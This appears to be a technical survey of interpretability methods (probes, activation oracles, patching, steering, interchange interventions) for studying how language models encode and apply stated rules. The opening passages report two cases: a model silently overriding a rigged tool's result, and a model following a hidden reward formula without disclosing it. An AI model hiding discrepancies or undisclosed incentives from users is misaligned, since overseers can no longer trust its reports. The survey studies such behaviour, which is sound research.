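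In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a stated rule. The prompt told the model to do a sum with a tool and report the result accurately. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still processing the question, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for "ends in 92" did. These features help explain why the model broke the rule, but they represent the competing answers rather than the rule.

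Training doesn't reward a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for finding features people can understand, and its features can miss information the model encodes. The names given to features are also uncertain, because a name may describe something that usually accompanies the feature's real role. If no feature for a rule turns up, the SAE may have missed the rule or split it among several features.

### Translating activations into words

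Other methods use a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations, including questions about that model's system prompt. The researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of certain tokens. They could ask an oracle, for instance, which word the instruction requires.

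Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which don't need questions with known answers. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

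Methods that use one model to describe another's activations have much the same problem with stated rules as the probe that detects a word. An activation may contain enough information for the describing model to recover the prompt and work out the answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and recommends tests that are hard for a model with access only to the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), neither of the two approaches tested beat a baseline that had no access to the other model's activations.

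Natural language autoencoders have done better on one such comparison. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of texts, such as a person's native language from an essay they wrote in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But a stated rule appears explicitly in the prompt, so success on hidden attributes doesn't show that a description of activations contains more information about a rule than the prompt does.

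The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they contained many false claims about the text the model had processed, although claims about its general theme were more reliable than those about specific details. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training, so the omission of a concept from a description is weak evidence that it is absent from the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle expresses in words is a poor guide to its accuracy.

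In the experiment closest to testing a stated rule, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a short formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalized. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the formula. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

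Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their view, the edit shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs. The same change would shift the answer in the same direction in each case.

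## Patching and steering: testing whether encoded information is used

Probes don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. To test this, researchers change an activation while the model runs, mostly by activation patching or steering, and see how this affects the answer.

### How patching and steering work

Activation patching needs two prompts. In the running example, one could be the last-word rule with the list "lamp, river, coat" and the other the first-word rule with the same list. The researcher runs the model on the last-word prompt and saves its activations. During a run on the first-word prompt, the researcher then overwrites the activation at one token position i and layer ℓ with the saved one:

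h(i, ℓ) in the first-word run ← h(i, ℓ) from the last-word run

The remaining layers continue from the altered state, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes from "lamp" to "coat".

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises that the choice of prompts limits what a patch can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the states that depend on the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that depend on the language. Patching between a rule that says "first" and one that says "last" can find only states that differ between the two rules, so it would miss a component that does the same thing under both, such as one that marks where the list begins.

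Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation:

h ← h + αv

α sets how far the activations are shifted along the vector, and a negative α shifts them in the opposite direction. The vector is often the direction of a probe or the difference between the average activations under two conditions.

The simplest way to measure the effect of either intervention is to count how often the answer changes. A finer measure is the change in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured in nats. A change of one nat multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7. If "lamp" is nine times as likely as "coat", an intervention must shift the difference by about 2.2 nats to make them equally likely.

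### Sufficient and necessary states

If patching a state from the last-word run into the first-word run changes the model's answer from "lamp" to "coat", that state was sufficient, in that context, to produce the last-word answer. To test whether it is also necessary, the researcher replaces it in the last-word run with the corresponding state from the first-word run and checks whether the model still answers "coat".

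Heimersheim and Nanda use cases like the following to show that the two directions of patching can give different results. Suppose the model answers "coat" only when two attention heads both give their last-word outputs. Patching one head's last-word output into a first-word run would then have no effect, but replacing either head's output in a last-word run would stop the model from answering "coat". If either head were enough by itself, patching one output into a first-word run would produce "coat", and replacing only one in a last-word run would have no effect.

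Some patches also succeed whatever the mechanism is. Before the first layer, the activation at the word "first" depends only on that word, so patching it has the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. After the last layer, the model computes its next token from the activation at the final position alone, so patching that activation copies the other run's answer. Only patches between these two points can help explain how the model uses the rule.

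A successful steering experiment shows that adding v is sufficient to shift the output, but not that the model relies on v in ordinary runs. To test necessity, a researcher can remove the direction instead. If v has length 1,

h ← h − (v · h)v

deletes the part of the activation that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then stops following the rule, it needed that part.

### Backup components and unnatural states

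A model may compensate for the change, which makes negative results hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which normally contribute little to a task but take over when another head stops working. In one study they cite, backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a head added 10 units to the score for "lamp", disabling it would lower the score by only about 3, so the head would look much less important than it is.

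*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives other reasons why a patch might fail. The saved state may not fit the rest of the run it is patched into, or the behaviour may depend on information spread across more than one activation. It recommends combining patching with other interventions, new prompts, and control patches that insert unrelated states.

Positive results can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range the network normally produces. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a hidden pathway. Suppose a neuron switches on only when its input exceeds 10, and no ordinary prompt brings the input above 3. A strong steering vector might raise it to 12. If the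 neuron happened to raise the probability of the last item in a list, the model would answer "coat", as the researcher had predicted, but through a pathway it never normally uses.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there is no ground truth for checking a method. Patching from another real prompt reduces the risk of succeeding for the wrong reason, because it tends to keep activations closer to their normal range than zeroing them does (Heimersheim and Nanda). Steering is riskier because there may be no prompt that produces the state h + αv, especially when α is large.

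### Finding where an instruction takes effect

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, patched prompts very similar to the running example. The model's three tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word such as "moonlight", to look up the value of a named field, and to say which of two people wanted to go to a certain place. The two prompts in each pair differed only in a keyword, such as "first" or "last".

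The researchers tested three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. At each layer, they replaced the activation at the keyword and measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model gave the other prompt's answer. The flip rate was high from the earliest layers, then fell to nearly zero. They fitted a step function to each curve to find the layer where the rate dropped, which they call the "onset". The onset varied between tasks and models. They interpret it as the layer by which the model has finished reading the instruction and started to carry it out.

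The high rate at the start was inevitable, because changing the keyword's activation there is nearly the same as changing the keyword. The fall is more informative because it shows that other positions have already received the relevant information from the keyword's position, and that later layers rarely depend on that position again.

But the experiment doesn't show what those positions received. They could have received a copy of the word "last", a summary of the instruction or the finished answer. In these prompts, the word "moonlight" comes before the instruction, so the activation at "last" may already contain the answer, "t". Both prompts in a pair contain the same word, so a patch that transferred a rule would give the same result as one that transferred an answer.

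As a control, Pola and Balasubramanian patched words from the content part of the prompt and got a flip rate of zero. However, the content is identical in both prompts and comes before the keyword, so its activations are identical too. The patch therefore changed nothing, and the flip rate had to be zero. Patching words that follow the keyword would have been a better test.

They also tested two-step tasks, such as looking up a field and then giving the first letter of its value. The onset came at about the same layer as in the one-step tasks. They take this as evidence that a more complex procedure doesn't move the onset deeper into the model. But the prompts in each pair differed only in the keyword for the first step, so the experiment could not show when the second step took effect.

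In the largest model, patching the final token of the prompt had almost no effect before the onset and a growing effect after it. Some such effect must appear, because the answer has to reach the final position before the model can produce it. The study therefore narrows down when information leaves the keyword but is compatible with all four accounts of how the model represents the rule.

### Why "do not say X" fails

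*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies a stated rule that models often break. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete a sentence such as "The capital of France is" with one word, under an instruction not to use the word "Paris". Rana first measured the probability P₀ that the model would give the forbidden word when the prompt did not prohibit it, and calls this the "semantic pressure". The experiment used 2,500 prompts, with 16 sampled answers to each.

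When P₀ was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers. When P₀ was 0.8 or higher, it did so in 44%. A fitted curve gives the probability of a violation as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀)).

The curve describes the averages well, but individual prompts varied widely around it.

The prohibition usually had some effect even when it failed. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the probability of the forbidden word by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by 0.19 when it didn't. In the 62 failures with P₀ below 0.2, the prohibition raised the probability by 0.41. Rana notes that part of this contrast follows from the definition, because a case counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is the model's top choice.

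Attention was higher on "Paris" than on "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this pattern can't explain the difference between them. Researchers who examined only the failures could easily have mistaken it for the cause.

Rana then patched 250 prompts, half of them failures. At the position where the model starts its answer, Rana replaced the residual stream with the one from a run without the prohibition. The table gives the largest change in the probability of the forbidden word within each group of layers.

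| Layers patched, one at a time | Largest change where the model obeyed | Largest change where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18–19 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| 20–23 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| 24–25 | +0.07 | −0.15 |
| 26–27 | +0.38 | −0.14 |

Rana concludes that layers 20 to 27 carry the difference between obeying and violating the rule. The largest effect, +0.38 at layer 27, is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Layer 27 is the model's last layer, so patching its output restores the prediction the model makes without the prohibition, and the effect is just another measure of how much the prohibition lowered the probability.

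When the model obeyed, removing the prohibition's influence from the answer position after layer 25 raised the probability of the forbidden word by no more than 0.07, while doing so after layer 26 raised it by 0.24. The last two layers must therefore be able to apply most of the suppression, presumably by drawing on the positions where the prohibition appears. This also explains why patching the early layers did nothing, since, as Rana points out, later layers can still get the instruction from elsewhere in the prompt.

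The negative values for failures depend partly on how Rana chose the prompts. The patched set contained equal numbers from five ranges of P₀, so about a fifth of its failures had P₀ below 0.2, compared with a tenth of failures in the full set. The prohibition tends to backfire when P₀ is that low. In the full set, 70% of failures had P₀ of at least 0.8, where the prohibition usually helped a little.

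These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, some patches reused a state that earlier patches had altered. Rana reran every experiment and added a check that patching nothing leaves the output unchanged. Any patching study could include this check.

### Constraints that a model encodes but may not apply

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested the gap between encoding and use more directly. They begin with a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The prompt doesn't state this constraint, so the model has to infer it from general knowledge. The study therefore doesn't test whether models use stated rules, but its method could be adapted to do so.

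The researchers wrote four versions of each of 100 such scenarios:

- The Active version is the original question, in which the constraint applies but the prompt doesn't mention it.
- In the Removed version, the scenario changes so that the constraint no longer applies.
- The Explicit version adds a sentence that states the constraint.
- The Salience Control adds a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place, to check whether any extra sentence would help.

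Qwen3-14B correctly answered 76% of the Active questions, 94% of the Explicit ones and 69% of those with the neutral sentence. GPT-OSS-20B scored almost the same. Stating the constraint therefore helped both models, while the extra text alone did not.

Li and colleagues then applied four tests to the models' activations at the end of the prompt. They set the thresholds in advance.

| Test | Requirement | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
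|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A probe tells Active from Removed prompts with over 80% accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | The probe works equally well for both kinds, within 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Routing | The probe's score has a correlation of at least 0.30 with the model's preference for the correct answer | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair, Active prompts | A patch from the Explicit version raises that preference by over 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
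| Repair, Removed prompts | The same patch changes it by no more than 1 nat | −0.84 | +0.03 |

A shift of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 590. Li and colleagues conclude that both models encode the constraint but fail to use it in the decision, and that a patch can fix this in Qwen but not in GPT-OSS.

The probe accuracies are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem, because Active and Removed prompts differ in wording and the paper reports no classifier trained on wording alone. If the researchers tended to remove constraints in similar ways, the probe could have learned to recognise their edits.

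The successful repair in Qwen is good evidence that something in the patched state affects the answer. It may not be what the probe detected, because the patch replaced the entire activation and not just the part along the probe's direction. Qwen failed the routing test but passed the repair test, which would make sense if the two tests measured different things. The patched state could also have contained the finished answer from the Explicit run, but a finished answer should also have changed the model's preference on Removed prompts, where the patch had only a small effect.

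GPT-OSS may still use the constraint even though the repair failed. Li and colleagues patched only one position at one layer, and they acknowledge that patching several layers might work. Rana's results show how a single patch can fail, since later layers can draw on unpatched positions.

The measure may also have been unsuitable. Before patching, GPT-OSS's average preference for the correct answer on Removed prompts was only 0.05 nats, yet it answered 87% of them correctly. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its preference at the end of the prompt may have been only weakly related to its final answer.

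### Steering a conflict between two instructions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied what happens when two stated rules contradict each other. For example, the system prompt might ask for JSON while the user asks for plain prose. The researchers wrote 41 such pairs, tested each with the rules in both arrangements, and used programs to check which rule the answer followed.

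All eight models followed at least 94% of the rules when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Llama could follow the individual rules, so its low score reflects how it resolved conflicts between them.

Before Llama began to answer, probes could easily decode from its activations which rule would win. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which is the average of its accuracies on cases where the system's rule won and cases where the user's rule won. A classifier given only the two conflicting rules, which one came from the system and how the prompts were phrased reached 0.80.

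This comparison probably exaggerates what the activations add. The simpler classifier gave each feature a separate weight and could not account for combinations of features. If Llama tended to write prose rather than JSON no matter who asked for which, the rule it followed would depend on the combination of the rule pair and its arrangement. A surface classifier that could learn such combinations might have come closer to 0.97.

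The researchers tested steering on four conflicts: JSON versus plain text, bulleted versus numbered lists, past versus present tense, and starting with "Hello" versus "Greetings". They trained a separate probe on each conflict and added the probes' directions to the activations at layer 12. Each setting produced 768 answers.

They counted only coherent answers as successes, because strong steering can produce nonsense that passes an automatic check. In one setting, 27.6% of the answers appeared to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of all the answers were repetition loops. Some errors remained even among coherent answers. For example, the program that checked for the present tense mainly looked for past-tense verbs, so it accepted an answer in the future tense. Excluding broken answers also means that a vector that ruined most answers could still score well on the few that remained.

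| Direction added in Llama-3.1-8B | Coherent answers that followed the system |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| One conflict's probe, α = 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, α = 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, α = 7 | 0.530 |
| Direction that best separated the outcomes | 0.156 |

The direction that best predicted the winner therefore had almost no power to change it. The way the researchers calculated that direction helps to explain why:

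w = Σ⁻¹(μ_system − μ_user)

The two μ terms are the average activations when the system wins and when the user wins, and Σ describes how much activations vary around those averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives most weight to very consistent differences, even tiny ones.

Suppose one number in the activation is 2 units higher on average when the system wins, with a standard deviation of 1. Another is only 0.2 higher, but its standard deviation is 0.05. If the two vary independently, the formula gives them weights of 2/1² = 2 and 0.2/0.05² = 80. These weights suit prediction because a classifier using only the first number would identify the winner 84% of the time, and one using only the second would do so 98% of the time. But a steering vector of length 7 in this direction would move the first number by less than 0.2 and the second by 7, which is 35 times its usual difference. If later layers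 depend mainly on the first number, steering this way would hardly affect the winner and could easily disrupt the text. In the experiment, the best-separating direction caused refusals and repetition.

As with the compliance probes of Heo and colleagues, a probe might also detect the type of conflict and predict which instruction usually wins. In that case, adding a signal for "list conflict" to the activations wouldn't make the model follow the system instruction.

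Averaging the four probes may have worked better because it reduced such details. If each probe combined a shared part of size 1 with a part of size 2 specific to its own conflict, the shared part would make up 1/√5, or 45%, of the length of a single probe's direction. Averaging the four would raise this to 1/√2, or 71%, if the specific parts were unrelated.

Even the averaged direction may not represent the system's authority. It raised compliance to 0.85 when the system asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, but compliance stayed near zero when the system asked for JSON and the user asked for plain English. The tense conflict showed the same asymmetry. In those two conflicts, the direction may have just pushed the model towards plain English or one of the tenses, regardless of who asked for it.

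Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found a clear case of this in the same model. Probes could predict which instruction the model would follow, with an AUROC above 0.89. Zeng then tried to strengthen the system prompt's influence with a vector based on a different kind of conflict, in which the prompt said that most people supported one of the instructions. When the system prompt required the word "like" at least ten times and the user asked for fewer than two, strong steering produced 20 uses in barely coherent text, which met the system prompt's requirement. When the requests were swapped, so that the system prompt required fewer than two, the same vector produced 339 uses. A vector that favoured the system prompt would have increased the number in the first case and reduced it in the second.

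## Interchange interventions: testing whether the model has the parts a rule requires

A second test, with the two requests swapped, showed that Zeng's steering vector made the model repeat a word whatever the system prompt required. In the first test, the vector had seemed to strengthen the system prompt. An interchange intervention includes this kind of check. Before making a swap, the researcher predicts what the model should output if it has the parts the hypothesis proposes.

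### Writing the hypothesis as an algorithm

The method rests on the theory of causal abstraction. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, and tests whether changes inside the network have the same effects as changes to those variables. For the running example, the algorithm could be:

1. Set *position* to the end of the list that the rule names, "first" or "last".
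2. Set *items* to the words of the list, in order.
3. Return the word in *items* at *position*.

The researcher then maps each variable to part of the model's activations. For instance, they might map *position* to the layer 12 activation at the end of the instruction.

A variable may be spread over several numbers. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network, one part of which checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. It computes

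a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the inputs are equal, a and b are both 0. Otherwise exactly one is positive. The variable "the inputs are equal" therefore corresponds to the pair, and it is true when a = b. The value of a alone doesn't determine it, because a is also 0 whenever x₁ is smaller.

In a language model, a variable might take up a few directions in an activation of several thousand numbers. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the swap as

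h_new = P·h_donor + (I − P)·h_recipient

The donor run supplies the new value, and the recipient run receives it. P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. The recipient therefore gets the donor's value for one variable and keeps the rest of its own activation. Patching a whole activation is the special case in which P keeps the entire vector.

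Researchers rarely know the directions beforehand. They can use distributed alignment search to train P on many pairs of prompts so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible, and then test P on new pairs. Muratore and Mathis allow only linear mappings, because an unrestricted mapping would make the test trivial.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For N pairs of a donor d and a recipient r,

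IIA = (1/N) · Σ 1[M(r ← d) = A(r ← d)]

M(r ← d) is the model's output after the swap in its activations. A(r ← d) is the algorithm's output after the same swap of its variable. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

A high score means little without a baseline. If a researcher gives each donor and each recipient one of the two rules at random, the donor and recipient have the same rule in half the pairs. The algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a swap that does nothing scores 0.5.

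Muratore and Mathis also point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output. Two algorithms that predict the same output for every swap must therefore get the same score. One might look up the word at *position*, which fits the variable-binding account. Another might use *position* to choose between two unrelated routines, one for each end of the list, which fits the separate-skills account. No IIA score on this pair of rules could distinguish the two.

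### A worked swap

Suppose the donor prompt contains the first-word rule and the list "lamp, river, coat", and the recipient prompt contains the last-word rule and the list "stone, apple, kite". Without intervention, the model answers "lamp" to the donor and "kite" to the recipient. The researcher then copies the state that supposedly holds *position* from the donor run into the recipient run.

| Answer after the swap | What it indicates |
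|---|---|
| stone | The state carried the donor's rule, and the model applied it to the recipient's list |
| lamp | The state carried the donor's finished answer |
| kite | The swap had no effect on the answer |
| Anything else | The swap probably disrupted the model |

The two lists must have no words in common, so that a carried rule and a carried answer lead to different words.

The position of the swap also matters. If the instruction comes before the list, the activation at the end of the instruction can't contain "lamp", because the model hasn't read that word yet. By the final token, which comes after the list, the model may already have found "lamp", and by the last layers it must have. A swap at the final token is still informative if it produces "stone", because transferring a finished answer would produce "lamp". If it does produce "lamp", the activation may have been taken after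 the model had found the answer.

The answer "kite" is harder to interpret, because later layers can still attend to the word "last" at its own position in the recipient's instruction. A single swap may also be too weak. In eight stated-rule tasks, Bigoulaeva and colleagues moved activations from the last token of the instruction into a prompt with no instruction. Moving them at two layers together helped the model recover the answer by more than the sum of the effects of moving them at each layer alone. Swapping activations at every layer and every token of the instruction would avoid this problem but would amount to replacing the instruction.

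Even the answer "stone" could come from a trace of the word "first" rather than from the rule. Researchers can check this by using as donors the same paraphrases and password prompts they use to test probes. Suppose they found the directions using only donors that say "first". If a donor that says "answer with the opening word" also produces "stone", a trace of the token "first" can't be the explanation. With the donor "The password is 'first'. Answer with the last word of the list", a trace of the word would change the answer to "stone", while the rule would leave it at "kite".

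Researchers can tell a digest with separable parts from an opaque one only if the rule has at least two parts. Suppose the recipient's rule is "answer with the last word in capital letters", and its normal answer is "KITE". Swapping in the donor's entire rule should give "stone". Swapping in only the position should give "STONE", which neither rule would give for this list. If researchers could find directions that, when swapped, reliably gave such mixed answers for combinations of position and format they hadn't used in the search, the model would have the separate parts that the variable-binding account requires.

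### Roles and words in induced rules

The most detailed evidence for such parts comes from rules that the model infers from examples. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B two complete groups of three random tokens and an incomplete third group. The third token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule, so the correct completion of "apple kite" is "apple" under ABA and "kite" under ABB. These rules correspond to the instructions "repeat the first word" and "repeat the second word". The model completed 95% of the groups correctly.

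The researchers used two kinds of swap that separate a word's role from the word itself. The examples below show only the incomplete group at the end of each prompt.

| Swap | Recipient | Donor | If the state carries the role | If it carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ABA, "apple kite", answer "apple" | ABB, "kite apple", answer "apple" | kite | apple |
| Token | ABA, "apple kite", answer "apple" | ABA, "kite apple", answer "kite" | apple | kite |

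In the abstract swap, donor and recipient have the same correct answer. A state that carries the donor's answer therefore changes nothing, while one that carries the donor's rule turns the answer into "kite". In the token swap it is the other way round. Yang and colleagues scored each swap by how far it moved the model towards "kite":

s = [z′(kite) − z′(apple)] − [z(kite) − z(apple)]

Here z is the model's raw score for a word without the swap, and z′ is its score with the swap.

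The results suggest three stages, each with its own attention heads. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the third word of each complete group attend to the earlier copy of that word and appear to pass on that copy's position in the group. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the complete groups and predict which role comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" fetch the word with that role in the incomplete group. The researchers found the first two kinds of head with the abstract swap and the retrieval heads with the token swap.

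The model also needed these heads. When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all heads were disabled.

This is good evidence that the model can represent a role separately from the word that fills it, which is a large part of what the variable-binding account claims. But the separation isn't complete, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head were mostly similar when the role was the same but also somewhat similar when only the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this remaining influence of the word may explain why the content of a problem can affect a model's reasoning. The swaps used only 20 prompts for each rule, and both rules involve copying. The experiments changed which word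 the model copied but never the operation, so they don't show that the model could combine the same role with a different operation.

### What further examples add

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) followed these three kinds of head in smaller models while adding examples to the prompt. Gemma 2-2B completed 17% of the ABA groups correctly with one example and 99% with ten. The heads with the largest effects stayed mostly the same, but the effects of individual heads grew by up to eight times. Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, and Qwen 3-4B a noisier one.

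Wessel then saved the outputs of these heads from runs with ten examples and inserted them into runs with fewer. With one example in the recipient, Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB. With no examples, the recipient was just a pair of words, which doesn't imply any rule. A patch from an ABA donor raised the rate at which Gemma answered with the first word of the pair from 1% to 56%, and a patch from an ABB donor raised the rate at which it answered with the second from 8% to 73%.

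The donors in these tests shared words with the recipients, and in the test without examples they ended in the same pair of words, so the patch could have carried part of the answer. Wessel argues that it carried more than an answer, because inserting a finished answer should have given the 99% accuracy that the model reaches with ten examples of its own, not 88%. This argument is weak because patching only some of the heads that carry an answer could also leave accuracy below 99%, and Wessel elsewhere attributes the gap to heads that the search probably missed.

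Donors that share no words with the recipient provide better evidence because they can't supply the answer. For this test, Wessel patched only the symbolic induction heads. In Llama, patching from these donors raised accuracy on ABA with one example from 60% to 83%, the same accuracy as with matching words. The unrelated donors produced about 69% of the effect of matching ones in Gemma and about 52% in Qwen. The heads therefore seem to represent the rule almost independently of particular words in Llama, but to depend more on them in Gemma and Qwen.

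Wessel concludes that examples amplify a circuit already in the weights. In one sense this has to be true, because a prompt never changes the weights. The informative finding is that the model relied on largely the same heads with one example as with ten.

Wessel also combined the average outputs of the important heads into one vector for each rule, multiplied it by 25 and added it to runs without examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% if the retrieval heads were disabled. Since a fixed vector can activate this circuit, a rule stated in words might do so too. This is a conjecture, because Wessel tested only rules induced from examples.

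### Whether instructions and examples use the same heads

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two ways of specifying a task directly. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and presented each task either with ten examples or with a short instruction. For each attention head, they averaged its output at the end of the prompt over many prompts for the same task. They then inserted this average into a prompt that didn't specify the task and measured

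effect of the head = P(correct answer with the average inserted) − P(correct answer without it).

A function vector is the sum of the averages from the 20 heads with the largest effects. Each average covers many different questions, so it can't contain the answer to any one of them. In prompts that contained only the question, adding the function vector computed from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. A stated rule can therefore produce an internal state that works in other prompts.

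The heads that produced this state were mostly different from those that mattered for examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion weights, and four in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. This overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 among the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4 heads on average.

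This matters for the research on ABA and ABB, where Yang and colleagues found that the heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads also tended to contribute most to function vectors from examples, with a correlation of 0.82. If instructions rely mostly on other heads, results about symbolic induction heads may not apply to stated rules. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, though, so this is only a reason for caution.

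Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that no common representation exists, because different heads can write the same information to the residual stream. They also had to use different uninformative prompts for examples and instructions, which may have affected which heads ranked highest. The uninformative examples had shuffled answers, so they still showed what an answer looks like. The uninformative instructions were random text, unrelated text, or an instruction for another task. Adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone in most models, which suggests that they carry different information, but adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well.

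Davidson and colleagues also found that instruction vectors from tuned models improved the accuracy of three base models, including OLMo 2, almost to the level of the tuned versions. The later layers of a base model must therefore be able to act on such a vector. This seems to conflict with Bigoulaeva and colleagues' evidence, also from OLMo 2, that the base model forms a digest of the instruction but doesn't use it to select how it processes the question. The two findings may be compatible, because Davidson and colleagues took their vectors from the end of the whole prompt, where a tuned model may already have turned its digest into something a base model can use.

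An interchange intervention could test for a common format more directly. The donor prompt would give examples of picking the first word, and the recipient prompt would state the last-word rule. If the swap produced "stone", later layers would be using the induced rule and the stated rule in the same way, regardless of which heads had produced them.

### Swapping one word of a stated rule

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, 2025) applied interchange interventions to two kinds of stated rule. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on the kind of puzzles Clark and colleagues gave to RoBERTa, with "true", "false" and "unknown" as the possible answers. All three models reached at least 93% accuracy.

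For conditional rules, the recipient might contain "If Dave is nice then he is happy", and the donor a similar sentence ending in "great". The researchers replaced the activation at "happy" with the one at "great" and asked whether Dave was great. For universal rules, such as "All blue things are nice", they replaced the activation at the final adjective in the same way.

With conditional rules, IIA in the first layer was about 50% in GPT-2, 30% in DeepSeek and 25% in Gemma, and it dropped sharply by layers 6, 4 and 7 respectively. With universal rules, IIA never fell below about 40%, and in DeepSeek and Gemma it stayed constant across all layers. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models finish processing the end of a conditional rule early but return to the end of a universal rule in every layer.

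The constant 40% probably comes from accidental agreement between the models' answers and the predicted ones, rather than from the swap. These models normally compute the answer from the last position, so replacing the activation at an earlier word after the last layer can no longer affect it. If the score is still 40% there, the models must give the predicted answer in 40% of cases without the swap, which is plausible with only three possible answers. A control without a swap would have shown how much of the 40% to subtract.

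The study also provides little evidence about how the models represent a rule, because the swap changed only one word of it. In the early layers, swapping that word is nearly the same as editing it in the prompt. Chauhan and colleagues say that the results may reflect how models process words in general, and they suggest swapping entire rules.

### Which comparisons does a model make?

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested competing hypotheses about the steps a model takes to apply a stated rule. The study used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights. Each prompt instructed Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gave a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly.

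The researchers wrote four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly. They then searched for directions in Alpaca's activations that behaved like each algorithm's variables.

| Variable in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
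| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Each algorithm's highest score is the best result across all layers, all positions and three training runs, so all four scores are somewhat too high. The two successful algorithms still score clearly higher than the other two.

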